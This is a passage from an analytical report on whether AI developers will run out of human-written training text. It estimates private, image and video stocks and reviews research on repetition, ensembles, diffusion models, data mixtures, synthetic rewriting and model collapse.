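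Hiring people to write is even less practical. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Those words would amount to about 88 trillion tokens before filtering for quality, and would also delay the exhaustion of training data by about two months.

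Private text is much more plentiful. For closed platforms, the paper estimates the amount of text on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit, then divides each figure by the site's share of web traffic. Facebook has about 100 trillion tokens and 3.6% of traffic, which implies almost 3,000 trillion tokens across all platforms, while the Reddit figures imply only 140 trillion. The geometric mean of the four results is 760 trillion, and the paper claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude. For messaging, it estimates more than 1,000 trillion tokens, based on the 100 billion messages a day that Meta's apps were handling in 2020.

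The table shows how long each source would delay exhaustion if developers added it to the 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web. The estimates generously assume that each new token is as useful as one from the web.

| Source | Estimated stock (trillions of tokens) | Delay if training sets grow 2.4 times a year | Delay if they grow 1.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed platforms | 760 | 13 months | 23 months |
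| Messaging apps | 1,000 | 15 months | 28 months |
| Images | 300 | 6 months | 12 months |
| Video | 1,350 | 18 months | 33 months |
| All four | 3,410 | 28 months | 52 months |

Adding text from closed platforms and messaging would more than quadruple the stock, but if training sets grow by a factor of 2.4 each year, it would delay exhaustion by only about 20 months. Villalobos and colleagues, who start from a higher estimate of the web's text, estimate a delay of about a year and a half. The delay is short because the new text is a fixed amount, while demand multiplies every year. If a training set used the whole web in 2028, the 2029 set would need 2.4 times as much text and the 2030 set almost six times as much. Slower growth in training sets would lengthen the delay, but the web's text would also last longer.

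Developers would get much less than the table suggests. The users of these platforms did not expect companies to train AI on their messages, and a model might reveal personal details to strangers. The writing is also likely to be worse. If a private token were worth a quarter of a web token, the 20 months would shrink to eight or nine. No single company owns all of the writing, either. Facebook and Instagram posts come to about 108 trillion tokens by these estimates, which would give Meta less than three extra months. Meta's messaging apps hold far more, but the privacy objection is strongest there.

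Email might be an even larger source. Villalobos and colleagues assume that one email in ten is unique and contains about 50 words, which gives 625 trillion tokens from one year of email. Ten years of email at that rate would delay the exhaustion of training data by about three years. However, the archives belong to many people and employers, and a developer would need access to most of them to gain that much time.

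### Images and video

Models can also learn from pictures and recordings, though it isn't clear how much text an image can replace. Villalobos and colleagues count each image as 30 tokens, midway on a logarithmic scale between an estimate of about three and the hundreds that image-processing software often uses. People take a couple of trillion pictures a year, so at that rate ten years of pictures would come to several hundred trillion tokens. Many of those pictures are presumably on private phones, so developers could not simply download them.

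The paper estimates the supply of video from the 500 hours that people upload to YouTube every minute, scaled up by YouTube's share of internet traffic. Its stated assumption is 30 tokens per second of video, but its total of 1,350 trillion tokens matches 10 per second. At 30, the total would be about 4,050 trillion, and the delay would be two and a half years instead of 18 months. If the useful content is mostly speech, three tokens per second is closer, which gives about 400 trillion tokens and a delay of eight months. The estimate therefore depends mainly on how much a model can learn from video that it could not learn from a transcript.

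Video, unlike old text, is easy to produce in much larger amounts. The paper calculates that if all 7 billion image sensors manufactured in 2020 recorded for a year, they could produce a thousand times the web's current stock. Almost all of that footage would be repetitive, and recordings of places like empty corridors would teach a model little about knowledge work such as preparing a budget.

### Machine-written text on the web

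Some of the new text on the web is written by machines. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models alone were generating 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. They estimate that internet users upload between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens a year, so OpenAI's output equaled 9% to 25% of that. Most of what chatbots write stays in private conversations, so these percentages are a poor guide to the share of web pages written by machines. But the volume is large enough to change the web if even a modest part of it reaches public sites.

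The human text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 still exists, and Common Crawl has kept copies of web pages since 2008. If the web grew by 10% a year, the top of the paper's range, and machines had written everything added since the end of 2022, 38% of the total would be machine-written by the start of 2028. Discarding all the machine-written text would make developers run out of data less than seven months sooner.

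Discarding only the machine-written part would be harder. Developers usually judge a quality filter by whether models improve when they train on what it keeps, so a clear explanation can pass whether a person or a model wrote it. A developer that wants to be sure of human authorship would have to use only the older copies, and its model would miss recent events, new software and current business practice. If the machine-written text stays in, how much harm it does depends on how models learn from each other's output.

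## How far can the same text be made to go?

A developer that has run out of new text can still get more from the text it has. It can train on the text again, change the training method so that repetition does less harm, or choose more carefully what to repeat. Most experiments on these methods use very small models, so how much the methods will help depends largely on whether the results carry over to training runs many thousands of times larger.

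### What a fixed supply costs

The term B/D^b in the scaling law is the part of the loss that more text can remove. A training run the size of Grok 4's needs about 40 trillion tokens at the usual ratio, and the adjusted stock of text is about 400 trillion. The table shows how far the term falls as the token count rises from 40 trillion to 400 trillion.

The first row uses the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. *Chinchilla Scaling* found that rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 made those constants fit noticeably worse, and that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Its own fit gives a data term about a third as large. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted the formula to new models trained on a different dataset and got almost the same fall.

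| Constants | Data term at 40 trillion tokens | Data term at 400 trillion tokens | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 0.064 | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.055 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| *Chinchilla Scaling* | 0.022 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.013 |

All four rows are long extrapolations, since none of the underlying runs used more than 500 billion fresh tokens.

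A fall in loss of 0.013 to 0.030 means that the model gives the correct next token about 1% to 3% more probability on average. With either set of constants, this gain from ten times as much text is still about half of Chinchilla's whole advantage over Gopher, which by the same formula is 0.056 with the original constants and 0.026 with the re-fitted ones. Beyond 400 trillion tokens, even an unlimited supply of new text could lower the loss by a further 0.007 to 0.033 at most.

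The formula may underestimate how much a lack of text raises the loss of large models, because it assumes the increase is the same for models of every size. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on 100 million to 400 million tokens and found that a lack of text raised the loss more for larger models.

A change in loss is also hard to translate into a change in skill. When Xu and colleagues improved the training of a model with 1.4 billion parameters, its loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317, about the same fall as in the first row of the table. Its score rose by 10.2 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but by only 2.2 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and two of the eight measures did not improve. The loss also changed much more on some tokens than it did on average, falling by at least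 1 on 6.6% of tokens and rising by at least 1 on 5.4%. A particular job could depend on tokens in either group.

Average scores across many tests are more predictable than scores on single tests. Qin and colleagues found that average benchmark results followed validation loss (the loss on text kept out of training) whether the training text was fresh, repeated or paraphrased. Loss is therefore a fair guide to whether repetition harms a model's general ability. But their models had at most 600 million parameters, and the tests were mostly short questions, which are very different from tasks such as preparing a budget report.

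### What another pass is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure the value of repeated text. They fitted this formula:

effective data = U + U·R\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a constant estimated at about 15. Effective data is the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss. With four passes, R is 3, so the effective data is 1 + 15(1 − e^(−3/15)) ≈ 3.7 times the unique text. Sixteen passes raise this to about 10.5 times, and no number of passes can raise it above 16 times.

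The web's 100 trillion or so tokens of good text would be equivalent to 370 trillion tokens of new text after four training passes and 1,050 trillion after sixteen. The adjusted stock of 400 trillion therefore assumes slightly more than four passes. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, sixteen passes would make the text last about 13 months longer, but the developer would have to pay for the compute for all sixteen.

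The evidence is best for about four passes over the same text. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters four times on 44 billion tokens, and its validation loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an equally large model trained once on 178 billion. Galactica, a much larger model with 120 billion parameters, went through its data 4.25 times. Its validation loss kept falling, but nobody trained a matching model on fresh text, so we don't know how much lower the loss would have been without repetition.

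### When repetition does harm

A model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text, which is known as overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in models trained for 44 passes. Their formula, in which extra passes can become useless but never harmful, substantially underestimates the loss of such models.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added an explicit penalty for overfitting. The simplest version of their law is

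L = E + A/N^a + B/(U(1 + R))^b + P·R·N/U

Here, repeated tokens count as much as new ones in the data term, but the last term adds a penalty that grows with the number of extra passes and the number of parameters per unique token, N/U. P is a fitted constant. In a more detailed version, each extra pass adds a larger penalty than the one before.

A test of the new law compared the model it implied was best for a given amount of text and compute with the one implied by the 2023 formula. With 500 million unique tokens and 2×10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2023 formula implied a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven passes over the text, while the new law implied 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model's loss was about 0.09 lower.

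Frontier models would have far fewer parameters per unique token than the 2.2-billion-parameter model in the test, which had 4.4. A compute-optimal run on 400 trillion tokens uses a model with 20 trillion parameters. If the text is 100 trillion unique tokens repeated four times, that model has 0.2 parameters per unique token. The simple law therefore implies little overfitting at the frontier in 2028, but Lovelace and colleagues caution that they cannot confirm their fitted exponents at that scale.

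Qin and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic result. In their law, R\* falls as models grow and as the number of unique tokens per parameter rises, instead of staying constant. With 20 unique tokens per parameter, R\* is about 4 for a model with 600 million parameters and about 2 for one with 3 billion. For 20 trillion parameters and 100 trillion unique tokens, the formula gives about 0.1. Repeating the web's good text any number of times would then add at most 10% to its value. The adjusted stock would shrink from 400 trillion tokens to 110 trillion, and the exhaustion date would come about 18 months earlier.

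That result applies the law to a model 33,000 times larger than any used to fit it, and some evidence suggests it is too pessimistic. For the 8.7-billion-parameter model from 2023, the law predicts that four passes over the same text are worth 2.7 passes over fresh text. The measured 0.5% increase in loss implies a value between 3.4 and 3.7, depending on which constants from the table are used to convert loss into tokens. The two studies used different text and training settings, so this isn't a clean test. Still, the law seems to underestimate the value of repetition in a model only 15 times larger than those used to fit it, which is a reason to doubt its extrapolation to 20 trillion parameters. Four passes probably keep much of their value in frontier models, but no controlled experiment has used a model close to that size.

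### Training with more compute than text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model they could train on 200 million tokens if compute were unlimited. With standard settings, more passes over the text or more parameters eventually made the model worse. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and makes memorisation harder. The best value for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, a single model with 1.4 billion parameters did as well as the standard method would with 2.1 times as much text. The standard method already repeated the text, so this gain is in addition to the gain from repetition.

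The researchers gained more from ensembles, in which several models train separately on the same text and their predictions are averaged. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each reduced the text needed by a factor of 3.75. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. The researchers repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect the saving to stay constant for larger datasets, but they base that forecast on only four dataset sizes.

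An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run because every member has to process every request. Distillation avoids most of this extra compute by training one small model on text that the ensemble generates, mixed with the original text. A single distilled model with 300 million parameters kept 83% of the improvement from an ensemble of eight models its own size.

Kim and colleagues also report a 17.5-fold saving in training data when they trained an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one model trained on 73 billion averaged 39.2%. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the model trained on 73 billion tokens did not get all the same improvements. Changes to the training recipe raised the score on the smaller dataset from 30.6% to 40.6%, and almost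 four of those ten points came from updating the model after smaller batches of text, which was not done for the larger dataset.

If the measured 3.75-fold saving in data carried over to the frontier, it would delay exhaustion by about 18 months, assuming training sets kept growing at their historical rate. But it requires much more compute. A compute-optimal run on 200 million tokens needs about 1.2×10¹⁶ FLOP. Even the smallest tuned model in the study, with 150 million parameters and sixteen passes, used about 240 times that much, and the ensemble of five used roughly 10,000 times as much. Similarly, in the 2023 experiments, the best model that Muennighoff and colleagues could get from 100 million tokens took about 7,000 times the compute-optimal amount.

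Frontier developers will have far less spare compute than that when the text runs out. One compute-optimal pass through 100 trillion tokens takes 3×10²⁷ FLOP. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest run in mid-2028 would use 5×10²⁸ FLOP, about 17 times as much. The ratio would reach 240 in early 2030 and 10,000 in 2032.

Stronger weight decay alone may not help by 2028 either. Lovelace and colleagues found that it reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70% but made models worse when they saw the text only once. For 250 million unique tokens, the benefit outweighed this harm above 3.2×10¹⁸ FLOP, about 170 times the compute-optimal amount. For 500 million tokens, the threshold was about 130 times the compute-optimal amount. These thresholds come from small models and could be lower for frontier models, but they suggest that the methods that save the most data would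 start to help some years after the shortage begins.

### Diffusion models

An ordinary language model predicts text from left to right. A masked diffusion model instead learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens, using the words on both sides. The training program hides different tokens on each pass, so one sentence provides many different training examples.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary ones on 25 million to 100 million unique tokens. They estimated R\* at about 500 for diffusion models, compared with 15 for ordinary ones, and found that up to 100 passes were almost as good as fresh text for diffusion models. With 100 million tokens, the best ordinary model used 50 passes and the best diffusion model used 500. However, earlier studies found that diffusion models can need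 up to 16 times as much compute as ordinary ones when trained with only one pass through the text.

Most of this advantage seems to come from comparing diffusion models with ordinary models trained with too little weight decay. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42. The diffusion losses are upper limits, so the true loss may be below 3.48, and the two models were about equal.

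Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on randomly masked copies of the text as well as the originals, and the improvement was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much data. That would delay exhaustion by less than four months. Diffusion models do work at larger sizes. According to Prabhudesai and colleagues, LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, performed about as well as Llama 3 8B. That comparison doesn't show how well LLaDA would perform after hundreds of passes over the same text.

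### Choosing and mixing text

Developers usually mix a small amount of especially useful text with much more ordinary text, and repeat the useful text more often. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, tested such mixtures in more than 2,000 training runs, for example with a limited supply of German and unlimited English. The models could train on the scarce text 15 to 20 times before more repetition did harm, because the fresh text kept them from overfitting. Larger models overfitted sooner but still reached a lower loss.

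This is encouraging for office and professional work, where good examples are a small part of the web. A developer could repeat a modest collection of worked audits many more times than the whole web. But an earlier experiment that Muennighoff and colleagues cite found that models got significantly worse when just 0.1% of the training text was repeated a hundred times. Repetition also can't help with work that nobody wrote down.

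Strict filtering can also discard text that would be useful in a longer training run. Sedova and colleagues ranked web pages with an automatic quality score and built training mixtures around the best ones. In short runs, the top 5% worked best as the high-quality part. After about 5 billion training tokens, the top 10% did better because the smaller set was repeating too often. By 30 billion tokens, the mixture with the top 10% had a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1%.

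The amount of text good enough to train on therefore depends on the size of the run. As compute grows, developers can use pages they would once have discarded, so the stock is larger than a fixed quality threshold suggests. The gain is limited, because the estimate of 100 trillion good tokens already includes about a fifth of the web. Even if the added pages were as useful as the rest, doubling that share would delay exhaustion by only nine or ten months.

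Other kinds of text can also make up for part of the shortage. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of a model's training text with Python code without lowering its average score on 19 language tasks. Frontier developers already train on large amounts of code, so they have less unused code to add than they did in 2023.

Nobody has demonstrated any of these savings near frontier scale. The largest controlled comparison used 178 billion tokens of text, while the largest disclosed training set has 48 trillion tokens, including images and other media.

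| Study | Parameters | Unique tokens | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 10 million to 8.7 billion | 100 million to 178 billion | Repetition | Four passes worth about 3.7 fresh ones |
| Kim and colleagues | 150 million to 1.4 billion | 200 million to 1.6 billion | Strong weight decay and ensembles | 2.1 times less data for one model, 3.75 times for five |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 15 million to 1 billion, with tests up to 5 billion | 50 million to 6 billion | Strong weight decay | Overfitting penalty about 70% smaller |
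| Qin and colleagues | 14 million to 600 million | 30 million to 30 billion | Repetition | At most 5 times the data at 600 million parameters, less for larger models |
| Xu and colleagues | 72 million to 1.4 billion | 100 million to 400 million | Masked copies | 1.3 times less data |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | 7 million to 2.5 billion | 25 million to 100 million | Diffusion | Up to 100 passes almost as good as fresh text |
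| Sedova and colleagues | 101 million to 805 million | 10 million to 2.5 billion in the scarce part | Mixtures | Scarce part usable 15 to 20 times |

### The comparison with people

People learn from much less text than any of these models do. Suppose someone hears and reads 30,000 words a day. Over 30 years, that comes to about 330 million words, or 410 million tokens. Xiaomi's recent models trained on about 27 trillion tokens of text, some 65,000 times as much. Closing the gap would take about seven successive fivefold reductions in the text needed.

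A fifteen-year-old can do far more than a language model trained on the same number of words. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens, which is about 15 years of language at 30,000 words a day. They tested the models on everyday physical common sense and easy science questions, because harder tests would not have shown differences between models of that size.

The two word counts aren't entirely comparable. The human count leaves out everything people learn by looking, trying things and being corrected, as well as whatever evolution built into the brain. A language model also uses some of its extra text to learn facts from thousands of fields and dozens of languages, including many that a given job doesn't require, such as organic chemistry or Portuguese for an accountant.

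The gap proves, as Tom Davidson argued, that a much more efficient way of learning is possible, but it doesn't show when anyone will find one. The gap was just as visible ten years ago, and anyone who had taken it as a sign that a breakthrough was close would have been wrong. It also doesn't show that the better method would work from text alone or run efficiently on the chips that developers own.

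To avoid a shortage, developers don't need models that learn from data as efficiently as people do. A tenfold improvement in sample efficiency, which is how much a model learns from a given amount of data, would delay exhaustion by about 2.6 years at the historical growth in training sets. Delaying it indefinitely would require sample efficiency to improve about 2.4-fold every year at frontier scale. Experiments with small models have found savings of roughly that size, but mostly by using far more compute per token than a frontier developer could use in 2028. Sustaining that rate of improvement would take a method that needs less compute, and nobody can say when researchers will find one, even if AI systems speed up the search.

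## Can text written by models replace text written by people?

Developers who run short of human text can also have models write more text, and many already do. *BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the data-curation company DatologyAI, lists Kimi K2, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers report using or benefiting from rewritten text. Developers with enough compute can produce as much synthetic text as they like, but it helps only if models learn something from it that they would not have learned from the human text.

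### Four ways to make training text

The simplest method is rewriting, in which a developer gives a model a web page and asks for the same content in another form, such as an encyclopedia article, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. For long documents, the process described in *Kimi K2* splits the text into segments, rewrites them in order, joins the results and checks that the meaning still matches the source. Most of the information comes from the source page, although the model can add facts from its training or introduce mistakes.

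A model can also write new text from a topic. The public dataset Cosmopedia contains 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories that the model Mixtral wrote from prompts on chosen subjects. The prompts supply little more than the topic, so the facts come from what Mixtral retained from its training. Much of that knowledge came from text written by people, but the prompts include no source page to correct what Mixtral gets wrong.

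In distillation, a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. Rewriting can turn into distillation without anyone intending it. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained models on a collection of educational web pages and on rewrites of such pages by SmolLM2, a small model that had also trained on separate collections of mathematics and code. The rewrites came from a public set of 486 billion tokens introduced in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). In runs of 10²² FLOP, models trained only on rewrites had a loss of 0.80 bits per byte on mathematics and 0.53 on code, compared with 1.33 and 1.04 for models trained only on original pages. Bits per byte measures prediction error per byte of text instead of per token. SmolLM2 had probably learned much of the relevant mathematics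 and code from its other training text, and the new models learned it from the rewrites.

Distillation helps developers catch up, but the developer with the strongest model has no better model to copy. That developer can only make a stronger teacher model by using more compute, for example on an ensemble.

Developers can also generate many answers and keep only those that pass a check. Suppose a model solves a programming problem correctly once in 20 attempts. A hundred attempts yield about five correct programs, which tests can identify. Training on those five makes the model more reliable at a task it previously did only occasionally. The tests supply the new information, so the method depends on how accurate they are. Kimi K2's developers used this method to make records of agents working with software tools in simulated and real environments. Reinforcement learning relies on similar checks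 during training.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a less strict check for ordinary text. When a model stops improving, the developer adjusts the rewriter so that its text scores well on language quality, agreement with the source page and usefulness to that model. The rewriter then rewrites the same pages again. Because the usefulness score depends on what the model has not yet learned, each round can focus on that material.

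### Can a model learn from itself?

A model can learn from its own rewrites of pages it has already seen, because it doesn't learn everything in a page from one pass and pages often imply things without stating them. For example, an annual report may give revenue for two years without the growth rate. If a rewrite works out the growth rate, the model trains on the calculation as well as the two figures. The common objection that a model cannot learn anything new from its own output is correct in one sense. If a model has only seen a certain set of pages, its rewrites cannot reliably add facts about the world that those pages don't state or imply.

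Roberts and colleagues tested the objection by training a model once on 5 billion tokens of web text from before 2023 and having it rewrite the same text. They then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of originals and rewrites. They counted the rewriting in their compute budget. When the two models are equally large, it adds about two thirds to the compute needed to train on each rewritten token. At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture beat the best result from the original text alone.

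For a model with 3 billion parameters, repeating only the original text made the loss worse after three passes. At the largest budget, enough for 24 passes over the original text, the best of the six mixtures tested was 71% rewrites. By the paper's budget formula, that mixture contained nearly five passes over the original text and about 58 billion tokens of rewrites, almost twelve times the length of the original text. The loss was still falling slightly at that point.

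The rewriter had some help from a much stronger model, GLM-5.2. To teach it to follow instructions, the researchers trained it on 1,000 documents that GLM-5.2 had rewritten. These came to 7 million tokens, which is probably too little to carry much knowledge. On question-answering tests, training on the originals alone worked better up to a budget of six passes, and rewrites helped less when the researchers started from a different collection of web text. Still, the objection is wrong in its simple form, because the new models learned more from the same pages with the help of rewrites from a model no larger than themselves.

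### Why rare cases disappear

Training models on text written by other models is riskier when repeated over many generations, because each model may learn mostly from the previous one's output. This can lead to model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy.

Suppose a model trains on 100 budget reports, each with a different unusual error, and perfectly learns that each error has a frequency of 1%. It then writes 100 new reports, drawing one error at random for each. The chance that a particular error never appears is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so on average only 63 of the 100 kinds survive. A second model trained only on the new reports cannot reproduce the other 37. If each later model also trains only on the previous model's reports, an average of 47 kinds remain after two rounds, 27 after five and 16 after ten. Eventually, every report would contain the same error.

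An error that appeared in half of the original reports would almost certainly still appear after ten rounds. Larger samples also help, since a case that appears a hundred times in one generation's text will almost certainly appear in the next. Cases that appear only a handful of times are at risk of being lost, and these can matter a great deal in professional work.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved for simple mathematical models that collapse happens even when each model fits its data perfectly. In early collapse, models lose rare cases. In late collapse, their output looks little like the original data and often has much less variety. Real models also have limited capacity and imperfect training methods, and the resulting errors can make collapse worse.

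In a test with language models, the researchers took OPT-125m, a model with 125 million parameters that Meta had pretrained, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens in the articles, the model wrote the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next model trained on that dataset, and the process continued for nine generations. The researchers measured perplexity, the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model equally uncertain. It was 34 after training on the original articles. When later generations saw none of those articles, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, the models got only slightly worse.

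This design probably exaggerated the problem, because the models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so tends to leave out unusual wording. More importantly, real developers don't have to throw away the human text.

### Adding synthetic text to human text

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the original data with adding to it. They trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a dataset of 470 million tokens of simple children's stories, then had each model write a new dataset of the same size. The loss rose over the generations when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added them to all the earlier stories. Because adding stories also gives later models more text, they ran a control in which the dataset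 grew just as fast but contained only new stories. Those models still got worse, though more slowly.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of this result for linear regression. If each round's data replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulates, the extra error from round i is at most proportional to 1/i², and

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

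The total therefore stays below a fixed limit, no matter how many rounds there are. In the budget report example, keeping the originals would preserve all 100 kinds of error in the training set, but after ten rounds the originals would make up only 9% of the set.

The language experiment is weak evidence about human writing because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote its original data, TinyStories, in language simple enough for a kindergarten reader. In another experiment, on pictures of faces, error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated pictures.

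Later work supports keeping the human text but suggests a limit on how much synthetic text to add. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes one study in which accumulating synthetic data made the final model worse than training only on real data would have, and another in which models avoided collapse when the synthetic share was small. Research reviewed in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) found that regularly adding new human data also prevents collapse. A developer that had already used the whole web could keep its old text but would have little new human text to add.

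### Tests with mixtures

The collapse experiments used small models and deliberately extreme conditions. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) studied a single generation of synthetic data under more realistic conditions. They trained over 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters and on up to 200 billion tokens, to compare ordinary Common Crawl pages with rewritten pages and with textbooks that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote on given topics.

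Models trained only on rewritten pages did no better than models trained only on web pages. But in the larger runs, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster. In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text was around 30%. Models trained only on textbooks did notably worse. Models trained on one third textbooks began to do better than the web-only models after about 20 billion tokens, while those trained on two thirds textbooks did not.

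Kang and colleagues compare these results with an earlier finding by Dohmatob and colleagues that model collapse can occur with as little as 1% synthetic data. The rewritten pages caused no such harm, but the results for textbooks were closer to the prediction. This is probably because a rewrite keeps much of the unusual detail on its source page, while a textbook generated without a source page contains mostly what the model was likely to produce.

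The speed-up does not mean that rewriting would make the stock of human text 5 to 10 times larger. The web pages in the comparison were unfiltered, so rewriting them into clear prose gives some of the same benefit as removing poor pages. The estimate of 100 trillion tokens of good text already assumes that developers remove poor pages. Kang and colleagues also measured only loss, not performance on tasks.

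DatologyAI reported higher test scores from mixing synthetic text with web pages, but it sells data curation, so its results need independent confirmation. The training data in its main experiment was 60% ordinary web pages and 40% synthetic text. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 180 billion tokens of this mixture averaged 63.7% across 14 tests, compared with 56.6% for the same model trained only on web pages. The model trained on the mixture matched the web-only score after 23 billion tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters gained 6.7 points over a run of a trillion tokens. However, the company made its synthetic text from a better collection of pages than the one it used for comparison, so part of the improvement comes from choosing better sources.

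A smaller experiment in *BeyondWeb* controlled for this by using the same high-quality collection throughout. The researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens in total, with these average scores:

| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| 10 billion human tokens, used twice | 45.5% |
| 10 billion human tokens and 10 billion tokens of machine-written continuations | 46.2% |
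| 20 billion different human tokens | 46.2% |
| 10 billion human tokens and 10 billion tokens of rewrites of the same text | 49.2% |

Adding rewrites therefore worked better than doubling the human text. The rewriting model had trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and could have added knowledge, but this was probably not the main reason for the improvement. Using a rewriter with 8 billion parameters instead of 3 billion raised the score by only 0.4 points. In a comparison of four rewriters from different developers, the one with the lowest test scores produced the best training text. Kang and colleagues also found no advantage to a 70-billion-parameter rewriter over one with 8 billion.

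Format explains some of the improvement, because the tests consist largely of questions and less than 4% of the web text was conversational. But raising the conversational share to 50% with ordinary web pages improved scores by only 0.9 points.

Models may also learn facts better when the facts are worded in different ways. Moonshot AI tested this by training an early version of Kimi K2 on encyclopedia text and scoring it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Ten passes over the original text gave 23.8% correct answers, ten passes over a single rewritten version gave 27.4%, and one pass over each of ten rewritten versions gave 28.9%. Most of the gain came from the first rewrite. The company extended the method to other large collections of factual text, rewriting each at most twice. It lists factual accuracy, invented statements and use at very large scale as open problems.

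Roberts and colleagues' largest model had 22 billion parameters. With 32% rewrites, its average loss was 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for original pages alone. A third of that improvement came from one of the 16 test sources, a collection of computer code. The loss on Wikipedia text fell by a little over 1%, and on two samples of general web pages it didn't improve. Much of the average gain therefore looks like distillation from SmolLM2's broader training. Qin and colleagues had projected that paraphrases would stop helping above 7 billion parameters. The gain at 22 billion is evidence against that projection, but the run had plenty of human text, so it doesn't show how far rewrites could stretch a limited supply.

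### How far the human stock can stretch

Rewriting can probably double the effective supply of good human text, and a fivefold increase is possible but unproven. The main evidence for doubling is DatologyAI's comparison, in which training on 10 billion tokens of human text plus rewrites beat training on 20 billion tokens of human text. A fivefold increase would require several useful versions of every page, and the gains in small models would have to carry over to frontier models. The twelvefold figure from Roberts and colleagues measures the volume of rewrites, not how much new human text they could replace.

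If training sets keep growing at their historical rate, a fivefold increase would delay exhaustion by 22 months, compared with nine or ten months for a doubling. At the slower recent rate, the fivefold increase would delay it by about 41 months. The real delays could be shorter, because a model could get some of the benefit of rewrites from more passes over the human text. DatologyAI's comparison used that text only twice, whereas the adjusted stock of 400 trillion tokens already counts about four passes.

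Rewriting pages that developers would otherwise discard could add more, because it brings in facts that the model has not seen. In DatologyAI's tests, rewriting low-quality pages before adding them to good ones raised the average score from 45.6% to 48.6%. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports similar results in German. A model trained only on 73 billion tokens of textbook-style and blog-style text, rewritten from 84 billion tokens of mediocre web text, performed about as well as models trained on better original pages. About four fifths of web text falls below the usual quality threshold, so recovering all of it would increase the supply fivefold, although much of it probably contains little worth recovering.

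Rewriting should take little compute if small models continue to do it well. By the formula that Roberts and colleagues use, a model with 8 billion parameters could rewrite 100 trillion tokens for about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, less than 0.01% of the compute in a frontier run of 5×10²⁸ FLOP. This is a major advantage over ensembles. But the rewrites may be shorter than the originals. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the rewrites averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the original documents. At that ratio, a developer would need almost two rewrites of each document to double the number of tokens.

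Nobody has published a test at anywhere near 100 trillion tokens. One of the larger public collections of rewrites, from Nvidia, has 1.5 trillion. The benefits may also level off. In DatologyAI's longer runs, the gains from question-and-answer rewrites levelled off, while a more varied mixture kept improving the results. Roberts and colleagues report that the gains from the synthetic mathematics text studied in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) levelled off at around 300 billion tokens.

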